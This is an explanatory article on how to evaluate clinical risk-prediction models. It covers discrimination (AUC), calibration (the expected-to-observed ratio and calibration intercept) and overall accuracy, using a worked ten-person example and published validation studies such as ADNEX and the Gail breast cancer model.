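# Evaluating risk-prediction models with AUC, the expected-to-observed ratio and mean squared error

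## What does a risk-prediction model claim, and how is the claim tested?

A risk-prediction model is a formula or algorithm that takes a person's characteristics, such as age, blood pressure or a test result, and returns the probability that a particular event will happen to them. Clinicians use these probabilities to decide who needs further tests or treatment, and to tell patients what to expect. For example, QR4 gives the probability of a cardiovascular event within ten years. Doctors can use it when they advise lifestyle changes or prescribe a drug, as Moons, Damen and colleagues explain in *PROBAST+AI* (2025), a tool for appraising prediction studies.

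*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 300 risk-prediction models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the prognosis of covid-19. Clinicians routinely use very few of them. One reason the article gives is that developers often fail to evaluate a model fairly in the kind of patients and clinics it is meant for.

### Event, population and horizon

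A predicted risk is a model's estimate of one person's probability of an event. To interpret it, a reader needs to know the event, the population, and the horizon, the period within which the event must happen to count. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) works through two examples: death within 30 days among people who have had a heart attack, and recurrence within five years among people with primary breast cancer. A diagnostic model has no horizon because it estimates the probability that a condition is already present. For example, ADNEX, the case study in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), gives the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant when she is due for surgery.

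Leaving one of these out changes how people understand the risk. When the actress Angelina Jolie wrote about her preventive mastectomy in 2013, she reported that her doctors had estimated an 87 percent risk of breast cancer. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, traces the figure to its apparent source, the website of a genetic testing company, which gave carriers of certain mutations a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70. The figure she reported omitted both the horizon and the words "up to".

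The heart-attack model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each of a person's predictor values by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(\beta_0+\beta_1x_{1i}+\dots+\beta_kx_{ki})}{1+\exp(\beta_0+\beta_1x_{1i}+\dots+\beta_kx_{ki})}$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted risk of person $i$, the $x$ values are that person's predictors, and the $\beta$ values are coefficients that the developers estimated from earlier patients. Other models, such as neural networks, calculate risk differently, but they too give the same risk to people with identical predictor values. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a person's predicted risk as the probability of the event in the subgroup of people who share those values.

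The subgroup depends on which predictors the developers chose. Dawid asks what "the risk" that a man, Sam, will die in the next 12 months could be. An insurer can look up how often men of Sam's age die within a year. Restricting the group to men who also share his smoking habits, and then his drinking and exercise habits, makes it smaller and changes the frequency each time. With enough detail, the group contains only Sam. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid finds no fully satisfactory way around it, though he regards the frequency among people "like Sam" as extremely helpful in practice.

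### Why one outcome settles nothing

If a model gives someone a risk of 0.20 and the event happens, the prediction could still be correct, because that risk means the event is expected in one out of five such cases. A single outcome can contradict a predicted risk only if that risk is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Barreñada and colleagues note that even with the best possible model, two patients with the same predictor values can have different outcomes, and that this "does not invalidate the prediction".

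One person's outcome carries a little evidence. An event is ten times as probable under a model that gave the person a risk of 0.20 as under a model that gave 0.02. But the worse model can easily do better on one person by chance, so it takes evidence from many people to separate good models from bad ones. Nobody can compare a predicted risk with the person's true risk either because, as Riley and colleagues point out, an individual's event probability is unobservable, and the data contain only a 1 if the event happened or a 0 if it didn't.

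Dawid's solution is to test predictions the way people already judge weather forecasters, by collecting many forecasts and looking at how often it rained. Over a long run, the average forecast probability should be close to the proportion of wet days, and a forecaster who fails this check loses credibility. The check can be made without assuming that each day had a "true" probability of rain. A risk-prediction model can be tested in the same way, by comparing the average predicted risk across many people with the proportion who have the predicted outcome.

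However, we learn little from a test on many people about how firmly to trust the number given to one of them. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to predict ovarian cancer, using 594 combinations of modelling method, measurement definition and hospital, each on 100 different training samples, and applied every model to the same 100 patients. With training samples of 10,000 people, generated synthetically from real patients, the middle 95% of the risks that the models gave to a single patient spanned 0.39 on average, and 0.99 for one patient. Yet the models discriminated well as a group. When only the sample varied, with the method and population fixed, the average span was 0.04. Some of the larger spread comes from training on patients in Rome or Malmö instead of Leuven, and a change of population ought to change the risk. Even so, two models that pass the same population-level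 tests can give one patient very different numbers.

### What a test asks

A test on many people can put three questions to the predicted risks.

Discrimination is how well a model assigns higher predicted risks to people who have the event than to people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, also called the c statistic, which is 0.5 for a model that cannot separate the two groups and 1 for a model that separates them perfectly.

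Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed event rates. If a model gives each of 100 people a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should have the event. *Assessing the performance of prediction models* (Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues, 2010) describes calibration similarly. The expected-to-observed ratio (E/O ratio) is a simpler check of whether the model predicts the right total number of events.

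Overall accuracy is how close the predicted risks are to the outcomes of 0 and 1. The mean squared error, called the Brier score when applied to predicted risks, measures this closeness and depends on both discrimination and calibration.

In an invented example, a finished model estimated each of ten people's risk of developing a certain cancer within ten years. Researchers then followed all ten for the full period, and two developed the cancer.

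| Person | Predicted risk | Event within ten years (1 = yes, 0 = no) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1 |

Person 6 had the event despite a predicted risk of 0.20, and person 9 did not have it despite a predicted risk of 0.50. Neither outcome shows that the model was wrong. Ten people are far too few to judge a real model, but this small example lets a reader check every calculation by hand.

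### Fitting and validating

Developers fit a model by estimating its coefficients from people whose outcomes they know. Validating the model means using those same coefficients to calculate predicted risks for a validation sample, then comparing the predictions with the observed outcomes. The coefficients stay fixed because re-estimating them on the new sample would test a different model. In the heart-attack example, the model was fitted to data from 2,188 patients in the western United States, of whom 135 died within 30 days. Riley and colleagues then applied the equation, unchanged, to 38,642 other patients from the same trial.

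Internal validation estimates how a model performs in the population that supplied its development data. A model usually performs better on the data used to fit it than on new people, a gap called optimism. To account for this, researchers split the data, cross-validate (fit on most of the data and test on the rest, holding out each part in turn) or bootstrap (draw repeated samples from the data). External validation tests the model on people from another place, period or setting. For example, ADNEX was developed on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study validated it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

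Researchers draw the line between internal and external validation in different places. For example, they might develop a model on a hospital's patients from before 2015 and test it on those from after 2015. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* (Collins, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) counts this as external validation, but the 2024 guidance by Collins and colleagues counts it as internal. The phrase "validation data" is also ambiguous. In medicine it usually means data used only to evaluate a finished model, but Moons and colleagues warn that computer scientists often mean data held back for tuning the model's settings, which cannot then be used to test the model independently.

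People also read too much into the word "validated", which means only that someone has tested the model, and it may have performed poorly. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that even a good result in one place doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere or later, because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. In *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of AI models for predicting sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery, one model's AUC fell from 0.78 in internal validation to 0.60 in external validation, while another's fell only from 0.738 to 0.730.

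### What a validation study estimates, and how precisely

A model has no single true AUC, because its performance varies between populations. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) explains that a conventional validation study estimates the value of one performance measure, for one fixed model, in the population that the validation sample represents. For example, UK Biobank, a popular source of British health data, recruited people aged 40 to 69, so a validation there doesn't show how a model performs in 80-year-olds, however many participants it includes.

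A study includes only a sample of its population, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. Ten more people with the same predicted risks as those in the table might have one event among them, or four. This variation is called sampling error, and it shrinks as samples grow.

A confidence interval expresses sampling error as a range around the estimate. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report an AUC of 0.91 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.93. The 95% describes the method that produced the range. If researchers repeated the study many times, each time drawing new women from the same population and calculating a new interval, about 95% of the intervals should contain the population's true AUC. The percentage that actually do is the method's coverage. Coverage can be lower than the stated 95%, in which case the intervals suggest too much certainty.

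Dawid discusses a card game in which the player loses on a diamond and wins on any other suit, so the long-run winning rate is 75%. The researchers who proposed the example gave a 95% interval of 66% to 82% for 100 deals and a narrower one, 74% to 76%, for 10,000. For a single deal, they calculated an interval of 12% to 99%. Dawid objects that the winning rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%, and that no interval usefully describes such a quantity. Likewise, the intervals in a validation study apply to a measure of performance across a group, and readers should not treat them as a margin of error around one patient's risk.

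The usual interval also treats the model as fixed. Sadatsafavi and colleagues contrast this with treating the model as the result of a development process that would have produced a different equation from a different sample. In their case study, they added this variation to the sampling error of the validation. It accounted for 12% of the total variance of the Brier score but 78% for the calibration slope, which measures whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough. A hospital checking how a published equation performs on its own patients can reasonably treat the equation as fixed, but someone deciding whether to collect more data and rebuild the model also needs to consider the variation from development.

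### How often studies leave out calibration

Many published validations assess only how well a model ranks people by risk. In the 2014 review, Collins and colleagues examined 78 articles from 2010 that externally validated a model, and 53 of them (68%) reported no assessment of calibration. Discrimination was reported in 57 articles (73%), though 17 of those gave no confidence interval. Five articles reported a Brier score.

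More recent practice looks better, at least in cancer research. *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement* (Whittle, Legha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed oncology studies published in June and July 2023. Of the 89 that included an external validation, 57 (64%) assessed calibration. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the reviews, since the 95% interval for this share is 22% to 44% in the older review and, by a standard calculation, about 54% to 73% in the newer one. But the older review covered all of clinical medicine, so some of the difference may come from the field rather than the passage of time.

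Reviews of other areas found lower rates of calibration assessment. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), which covered models that had reached clinical use, found a calibration assessment in 6 of 15 external validations (40%). The interval, roughly 20% to 64%, is too wide to show whether calibration was assessed less often for these models than for the oncology ones. Two reviews from 2026 mix external validations with studies that only developed a model. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* found calibration assessments in 70 of 156 reports on kidney transplantation (45%), and the sepsis review found an explicit calibration analysis in 9 of 45 studies (20%).

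Independent testing also remains rare. Whittle and colleagues found 287 eligible oncology studies in the two months they covered, and only three validated an existing model without also developing a new one. Of the 89 external validations, 22 explicitly described how the researchers calculated the predicted risks. Readers of the other 67 cannot reliably check that the model tested was the published one.

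## What does the AUC measure, and what can it not detect?

The AUC measures discrimination by comparing people two at a time. Each comparison takes one person who had the event and one who did not. The pair is concordant if the person with the event had the higher predicted risk, and discordant if that person had the lower one. The AUC is the proportion of pairs that are concordant, with half credit for ties:

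$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left[\mathbf 1(p_i>p_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1(p_i=p_j)\right]$$

Here $n_1$ people had the event ($y=1$) and $n_0$ did not ($y=0$), and $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula uses everyone's outcome, so it has to change when some people leave a study before the prediction horizon.

In the ten-person example, two people had the event and eight did not, which makes 16 pairs. Person 10 has the highest risk and ranks above all eight people without the event. Person 6, with a risk of 0.20, ranks above persons 1 to 5 but below persons 7, 8 and 9. So 13 of the 16 pairs are concordant, and the AUC is 13/16, or 0.8125. If person 7's risk had also been 0.20, one discordant pair would have been a tie, and the AUC would have been 13.5/16, or about 0.84.

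### Why it is an area

AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw it, choose a threshold and flag everyone whose predicted risk is at or above it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom this rule flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the event whom it flags. The ROC curve plots sensitivity, on the vertical axis, against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. These are some of its points for the ten people:

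| Flag everyone at or above | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 0.30 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 3/8 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

The curve rises to 1/2, runs right for 3/8, rises to 1 and runs right for the remaining 5/8. The area beneath it is 3/8 × 1/2 + 5/8 × 1 = 13/16, the same as the proportion of concordant pairs. The two are always equal because each person without the event adds a strip whose height is the share of people with the event who have a higher risk, so adding up the strips is equivalent to counting pairs. A tie moves the curve up and right diagonally, leaving half of a small rectangle under it. Some plotting software instead moves right and then up, as Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) note in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, which gives ties no credit.

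The AUC is also a rescaled version of the Mann–Whitney statistic $U$, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. If the ten risks are numbered from lowest to highest, the two people with the event have ranks 6 and 10, which total 16. The lowest possible total for two people is 1 + 2 = 3, so $U$ is 16 − 3 = 13, and dividing by the 16 pairs gives the AUC again. Ranking avoids comparing every pair, which saves work in real samples. For example, the 894 women in the ADNEX validation form 199,640 pairs. The DeLong method, a common way to calculate a confidence interval for the AUC, builds on this statistic.

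### Only the order matters

Halving all ten predicted risks leaves the AUC at 0.8125, because everyone keeps their place in the order. Person 10's risk falls to 0.35 and person 6's to 0.10. The average predicted risk falls from 25% to 12.5%, although 20% of the group had the event. Squaring the risks, or replacing them with the numbers 1 to 10 in the same order, would also leave the AUC unchanged.

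Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the harm this can conceal with ADNEX, an ovarian tumour model. Experts often recommend advanced surgery when the predicted risk of malignancy is 10% or more. If someone divided every ADNEX risk by 100, no woman could reach that threshold, however likely her cancer, and the AUC would still be 0.91. In expectation, no predictions can have a higher AUC than the true risks, but countless wrong ones can equal it, so a high AUC is no evidence that the probabilities are right. Recalibrating a model with one increasing function for everybody cannot raise its AUC, because it keeps the risks in the same order, but correcting the risks differently in different groups can.

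The size of the gap between the two predicted risks in a pair doesn't affect the AUC either. Ranking person 10 above person 1 (0.70 against 0.02) counts as much as ranking person 10 above person 9 (0.70 against 0.50). So patients' predicted risks can change a good deal while the AUC barely changes. Steyerberg and colleagues describe a cardiovascular model to which researchers added two predictors, a parent's history of heart attack and a blood marker of inflammation. The AUC rose only from 0.805 to 0.808, yet about 30% of people moved to a different risk category. Judging whether those moves were improvements would require data on those people's outcomes.

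### Why a perfectly calibrated model can have a low AUC

Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a risk of 0.09 and another 1,000 a risk of 0.11, and these risks are exactly right, so 90 people in the first group and 110 in the second have the event. Pairing each of the 200 people who have the event with each of the 1,800 who don't gives 360,000 pairs. Of these, 100,100 are concordant, 80,100 are discordant and 179,800 are ties, so the AUC is only 0.53. If the two risks are instead 0.02 and 0.18, and again exactly right, the average risk is still 10% but the AUC is 0.72. The second model has a higher AUC because risks differ more in its population, not because it is more accurate about its groups.

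There is a general formula behind this. Pick two people at random from a population with perfectly calibrated risks, and call the higher risk $p$ and the lower one $q$. The chance that only the higher-risk person has the event is $p(1-q)$, and the chance that only the lower-risk person does is $q(1-p)$. The first exceeds the second by $p-q$. Averaging this gap over all such pairs, and dividing by the chance that exactly one of two random people has the event, gives the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones. That difference equals $2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1$, so

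$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac12+\frac{D}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $D$ is the average difference in risk between two random people and $\bar p$ is the average risk. If everyone has the same risk, $D$ is zero and the AUC is 0.5.

Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, reaches the same relationship by integrating over the distribution of risk in a population. For risks spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, the result is

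$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac12+\frac{b-a}{12\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

Even if risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the AUC reaches only 0.83. Stern proposes reading the AUC as a measure of how widely a model spreads people's risks, so that of two models applied to the same population, the one with the higher AUC has separated people into more distinct levels of risk. This reading depends on calibration, because a model can also spread its predictions widely by exaggerating them, which doesn't change the AUC if the order stays the same. The AUC depends on how much of the real variation in risk the predictors capture.

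The AUC also depends on the average risk. Stern compares a population with risks from 0 to 0.02 to one with risks from 0.49 to 0.51. Both ranges are equally wide, but the AUC is 0.668 in the first population and 0.507 in the second. Some people in the first population have many times the risk of others, while everyone's risk in the second is close to 0.5.

The pattern is easier to see on the log-odds scale, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, on which logistic regression adds up its predictors. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses the approximation $\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi(\sigma/\sqrt2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the log-odds and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 give AUCs of about 0.64, 0.76 and 0.92. The approximation can be close. For a model of death within 30 days, *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression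 model* found an AUC of 0.853, while two formulas of this kind gave 0.849 and 0.855.

Raising or lowering everyone's log-odds by the same amount changes the event rate but has less effect on the AUC. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) calculated that a large shift of this sort changed the best attainable AUC by 0.0034 across 200,000 loans. The effect was larger in a simulation in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), where the AUC of the true risks was set to 0.80 at an event rate of 10% and lay between 0.77 and 0.83 at event rates of 3% and 30%. No model in that simulation could be expected to exceed these AUCs, because nothing predicts better than the true risks.

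### Comparing AUCs from different populations

Age is a strong predictor of heart disease, so a model can more easily separate people who develop the disease from those who don't in a study of all ages than in a study of only 60-year-olds. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes an analysis by Pennells and colleagues, who tested a coronary heart disease model in many studies. Its AUC rose by about 0.05 for every extra five years in the standard deviation of age. The article also reports that the AUC of QRISK2, a British cardiovascular model, was lower in general practices with older patients and more smokers, possibly because patients there resemble each other more or because the predictors have weaker effects among them. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a meta-analysis of American cardiovascular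 models, also found higher AUCs where age varied more. Among studies of women, those with more varied participants had the highest AUCs, but there was no such trend for men.

A drop in AUC at external validation is therefore ambiguous. One of the sepsis models mentioned earlier went from 0.78 to 0.60, and it's impossible to tell from these two numbers whether its coefficients were wrong for the new patients or the new patients were more alike. A stable AUC is ambiguous too. In one scenario in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, the predictors had weaker effects in the new population but the patients were more varied, and a test based on the change in AUC found no difference between the two populations.

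So a model with an AUC of 0.80 in one population is not necessarily better than a model with an AUC of 0.75 in another. To compare two models, researchers should apply both to the same people.

### Does the AUC mislead when events are rare?

Many machine-learning researchers think the AUC can be misleading when the event is rare. Suppose each of the eight people without the event in the example is replaced with ten people who have the same predicted risk. Now 2 of 82 people have the event, and 130 of 160 pairs are concordant, so the AUC is still 0.8125. But the positive predictive value, or precision, which is the percentage of flagged people who have the event, falls sharply. If a doctor flags everyone with a risk of 0.20 or more, it is 2 of 5 (40%) in the original group and 2 of 32 (6%) in the enlarged group. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, gives rough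 figures for a tool with an AUC of about 0.70: about 70% of its high-risk flags are correct if half of the people go on to have the outcome, but only about 10% if 3% do.

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that readers of ROC curves overlook this, because a false positive rate that looks small can still mean many false alarms. They recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (called "recall" in machine learning). Unlike the AUC, the area under this curve falls as events become rarer. In a simulation in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, reducing the share of people who had the event from 50% to 2.5% barely changed the AUC, from 0.759 to 0.755, but lowered the precision-recall area from 0.753 to 0.118.

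A random ranking has a precision-recall area equal to the event rate, so the model's area went from 1.5 times the random value to almost five times, and we can't conclude that the model was worse in the second case. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three models of fixed quality at event rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. Each model's median AUC stayed constant, but its precision-recall area changed with the event rate. They tried to remove this dependence by subtracting the random value or dividing by it, but neither worked.

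Richardson and colleagues trace the belief that ROC curves make models of rare events look better than they are to an aside in a well-known paper by Davis and Goadrich, who gave an intuition for it but did not demonstrate it. The belief still spread widely. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 424 papers claiming that the area under the precision-recall curve is better when one outcome is much rarer than the other, and 167 of them cited no support.

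McDermott and colleagues prove that the AUC and the precision-recall area give different weight to ranking errors. If two people are next to each other in the ranking and the one without the event has the higher predicted risk, swapping them raises the AUC by the same amount wherever they are (1/16 in the ten-person example), but raises the precision-recall area more if they are near the top. The precision-recall area therefore suits a laboratory choosing a few molecules for expensive experiments, but not early cancer screening, where the most serious errors are placing people with cancer near the bottom of the list. Choosing models by precision-recall area can also favour groups in which the event is more common. When the researchers simulated this with event rates of 5% and 1% in two groups, discrimination improved in the first group and, in the more realistic version of the experiment,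 got worse in the second.

I think the critics are right about false alarms but wrong about the remedy. The positive predictive value, at the threshold in use and for the event rate in question, is the better way to report how many flags will be correct. Saito and Rehmsmeier make a stronger point, that two models whose ROC curves cross can have the same AUC even though one is much better near the top of the risk ranking and the other is better lower down. Richardson and colleagues accept this and suggest measuring only the part of the area where the false positive rate is below, say, 10%. Van Calster and colleagues reject such partial areas because no decision-analytic argument supports the cut-off.

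Rare events cause a practical problem because a sample may contain very few of them. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) reports simulations based on health records in which 0.92% of cases involved a suicide attempt. The bias and instability of the estimated AUC depended on the number of events, not the event rate, and the bias was close to zero with 1,000 events.

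### Hand's criticism

The statistician David Hand has a different objection: the AUC averages over thresholds, and the model itself determines how much weight each threshold gets. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) summarise the argument in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*. Let $c$ be the cost of flagging someone who will not have the event, and $1-c$ the cost of missing someone who will. A doctor who considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm has $c=0.1$ and, if the model is well calibrated, should flag everyone with a risk of at least 0.1. Let $R(c)$ be the average cost per person of doing so. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state Hand's result for a calibrated model as

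$$\mathrm{AUC}=1-\frac{\text{average of }R(p_i)\text{ over all people }i}{2\,\pi\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the event rate. In other words, the AUC averages the cost over many values of $c$, and the values are the model's own predicted risks. A model that gives many people a risk near 0.6 puts a lot of weight on doctors for whom a false alarm is worse than a missed case. A second model, tested on the same patients, puts its weight elsewhere. Hand finds this incoherent, because the relative cost of the two errors depends on the disease and its treatment and should not change with the model. The thresholds can be unrealistic as well. Clinicians whom the ADNEX researchers consulted considered thresholds between 5% and 40%, but every predicted risk above 40% still adds to the average.

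Hand's alternative, the H measure, applies one distribution of $c$ to all models. Hand and Anagnostopoulos admit that the choice of distribution is partly arbitrary. Their default distribution gives the most weight to values of $c$ near the event rate, so that missing a rare event counts as worse than a false alarm.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) reply in *Threshold Choice Methods* that the incoherence comes from an assumption about how people set thresholds. Hand assumes that they choose the best threshold for their costs. Suppose instead that they decide what share of people to flag, and set that share equal to $1-c$, so that they flag fewer people when false alarms cost more. If all values of $c$ are equally likely, the expected loss is

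$$L=\pi(1-\pi)(1-2\,\mathrm{AUC})+\tfrac13$$

The distribution of costs is now the same for every model, and in a given population a higher AUC always means a lower loss. The article compares a model with an AUC of 0.79 to one with an AUC of 0.67. When thresholds are set by share, the model with the higher AUC has the lower loss (0.188 against 0.248). But when users take the predicted risks at face value and set the threshold equal to $c$, the model with the lower AUC has the lower loss (0.231 against 0.328).

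The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they consider different kinds of decision. Hand and Anagnostopoulos limit their criticism to decisions that depend only on a person's own score, not on anyone else's. Flores and colleagues recommend the AUC when a fixed number of places, such as intensive care beds, must go to the people at highest risk and nobody knows in advance how many places there will be. Most medical decisions are of the first kind. A doctor can prescribe a statin to one patient without withholding it from another, for example. For those decisions, Hand's argument is a good reason not to choose between models on AUC alone. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, say that measures of this type are useful when the threshold is still unknown, but warn that the model that scores best on them may not be the best at the threshold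 eventually used. In either kind of decision, the AUC is still the probability of ranking a random pair correctly.

### Why no AUC is high enough to make a model useful

Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUC cut-off shows a model is good, whether events are rare or common, though researchers often want one. The ADNEX risks divided by 100 would pass any cut-off that the real ones pass, but using them would lead to women with cancer having the wrong operation. Perfectly accurate risks would also fail a cut-off of 0.80 in a population where people are much alike, while less accurate risks would pass it where people vary a lot.

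A model's usefulness depends on the decision it informs and the harm of each kind of error, which net benefit takes into account. It also depends on what doctors would do without the model. *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers* discusses an algorithm that predicts death in the near future, in a population where 2.3% of patients die. Identifying patients with a 40% chance of dying could be quite informative, but much less so if their doctors already know who those patients are. The AUC cannot show whether doctors already know.

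## What does the expected-to-observed ratio say about miscalibration?

Halving all ten predicted risks in the example left the AUC unchanged, but it also halved the number of events that the model predicts. The E/O ratio picks up this kind of error. The expected number of events, $E$, is the sum of everyone's predicted risks, and the observed number, $O$, is how many people had the event:

$$\frac{E}{O}=\frac{\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

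The ten risks add up to 2.5 and two people had the event, so the ratio is 2.5/2 = 1.25, meaning the model predicted 25% more events than occurred. With the halved risks, the ratio is 1.25/2 = 0.625, meaning it predicted 37.5% fewer events than occurred. Dividing $E$ and $O$ by the number of people gives the average predicted risk and the event rate (25% and 20% in the original example). Statisticians call agreement between these two averages mean calibration, or calibration-in-the-large.

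Checking mean calibration is often the first step in evaluating a model, according to Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*. They give a simple test of whether chance could explain a gap between $E$ and $O$:

$$z=\frac{O-E}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

If the predicted risks are correct and the sample is large, $z$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. For the ten people, $z$ is −0.5/1.20, or −0.42, so a correct model could easily produce a ratio of 1.25 in a group this small.

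### Direction and size

Many papers give the inverse ratio, O/E, so a value above 1 means the model underestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues report an O/E of 1.23 for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, because 23% more women had a malignant tumour than it predicted. The E/O ratio is 1/1.23, or 0.81. A reader who mistook 1.23 for E/O would think ADNEX overestimates the risk of cancer.

Sometimes even the ratio's label doesn't make clear which way it was calculated. In *External Validation of Lung Cancer Prediction Models Combining Epidemiological Predictors*, Feng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 30,404 people in Guangzhou. They define "E/O" as expected to observed in the abstract but as observed/expected in the methods. In the discussion, they write that the Bach model overestimated risk in smokers, but later say that far more of these smokers developed cancer than it predicted,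 which would be underestimation. In such cases, the best check is to divide the average predicted risk by the event rate, if the paper gives both.

An expected-to-observed ratio of 0.5 means the model predicted half as many events as occurred, and a ratio of 2 means it predicted twice as many. These errors are equally large in relative terms. They are also the same distance from zero on the log scale, where $\ln 0.5=-0.69$ and $\ln 2=0.69$, but on the ordinary scale 2 looks worse because it is further from 1.

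Averaging E/O ratios directly can mislead. If two studies find ratios of 0.5 and 2, the average is 1.25, which suggests overestimation. The same results expressed as O/E ratios are 2 and 0.5, whose average is also 1.25 but now suggests underestimation. Averaging the logs gives zero either way, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. However, equal distance from zero on the log scale doesn't imply equal harm. If 100 people have the event, a ratio of 2 means the model predicts 100 events too many, while a ratio of 0.5 means it predicts 50 too few. Treating people needlessly may also be more or less serious than failing to treat people who need it.

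### The calibration intercept

Some studies report a calibration intercept instead of a ratio. To calculate it, researchers fit this logistic model to the validation sample:

$$\ln\frac{P(y_i=1)}{1-P(y_i=1)}=\alpha+\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The predicted log-odds are an "offset", meaning their coefficient is fixed at 1 and the software estimates only the intercept, $\alpha$. (Estimating the coefficient as well gives the calibration slope.) The software finds the $\alpha$ that, when added to everyone's log-odds, makes the risks add up to $O$. A positive intercept means the predicted risks were too low on average, and a negative one means they were too high. For the ten people, $\alpha$ is −0.37, so adding it multiplies each person's predicted odds by $e^{-0.37}$, or 0.69.

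The intercept and the ratio always indicate the same direction of error, but models with the same intercept can have very different ratios. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. Its E/O ratio was also 0.81, by coincidence. The table applies that intercept to four invented populations, in each of which a model gives everyone the same risk.

| Predicted risk | Actual event rate | E/O |
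|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 69% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.94 |

When risks are low, odds and risks are almost the same, so multiplying the odds by 2.25 more than doubles the risk. When risks are high there is little room left for them to rise. For small errors the relationship is roughly

$$\ln\frac{E}{O}\approx-\alpha\,\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The fraction is close to 1 for a rare event and gets smaller as risks rise. In the ten-person example it is 1.43/2.5, or 0.57, which gives a ratio of 1.24, compared with the exact value of 1.25. An E/O of 0.81 for a rare cancer would correspond to an intercept of only about 0.21, a much smaller shift than ADNEX needed in a sample where 49% of women had a malignant tumour. The event rate also limits how high the ratio can be. If half of a sample has the event, the E/O cannot exceed 2, because predicted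 risks cannot exceed 1.

Van Calster and colleagues consider the ratio easier to interpret. I agree for a single study, but two ratios from populations with very different event rates are hard to compare without the intercepts.

### Validations of the Gail model

The Gail model for breast cancer, first published in 1989, shows how much the ratio can vary. It combines relative risks for five risk factors with the rates at which women of each age develop breast cancer or die of something else. Gail and Mai noted in *Comparing Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Models* (2010) that it was the only model in their comparison whose calibration researchers had assessed in general populations.

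*Validation studies for models projecting the risk of invasive and total breast cancer incidence* (Costantino and colleagues, 1999) tested two versions of the model on 5,969 white women aged 35 or over. The women were in the placebo group of a prevention trial, had annual mammograms, and were followed for four years on average. The original version had an E/O of 0.84 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.97). Most of the shortfall came from women aged 60 or over, for whom the ratio was 0.66. The second version, which predicts only invasive cancer, had a ratio of 1.03 (0.88 to 1.21).

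In *Validation of the Gail et al. Model of breast cancer risk prediction*, Rockhill, Spiegelman and colleagues (2001) tested the second version of the model on 82,109 women in the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running American cohort. The E/O was 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99), so the model predicted close to the right number of cancers over five years. But its AUC was 0.58, so it ranked the women only slightly better than chance.

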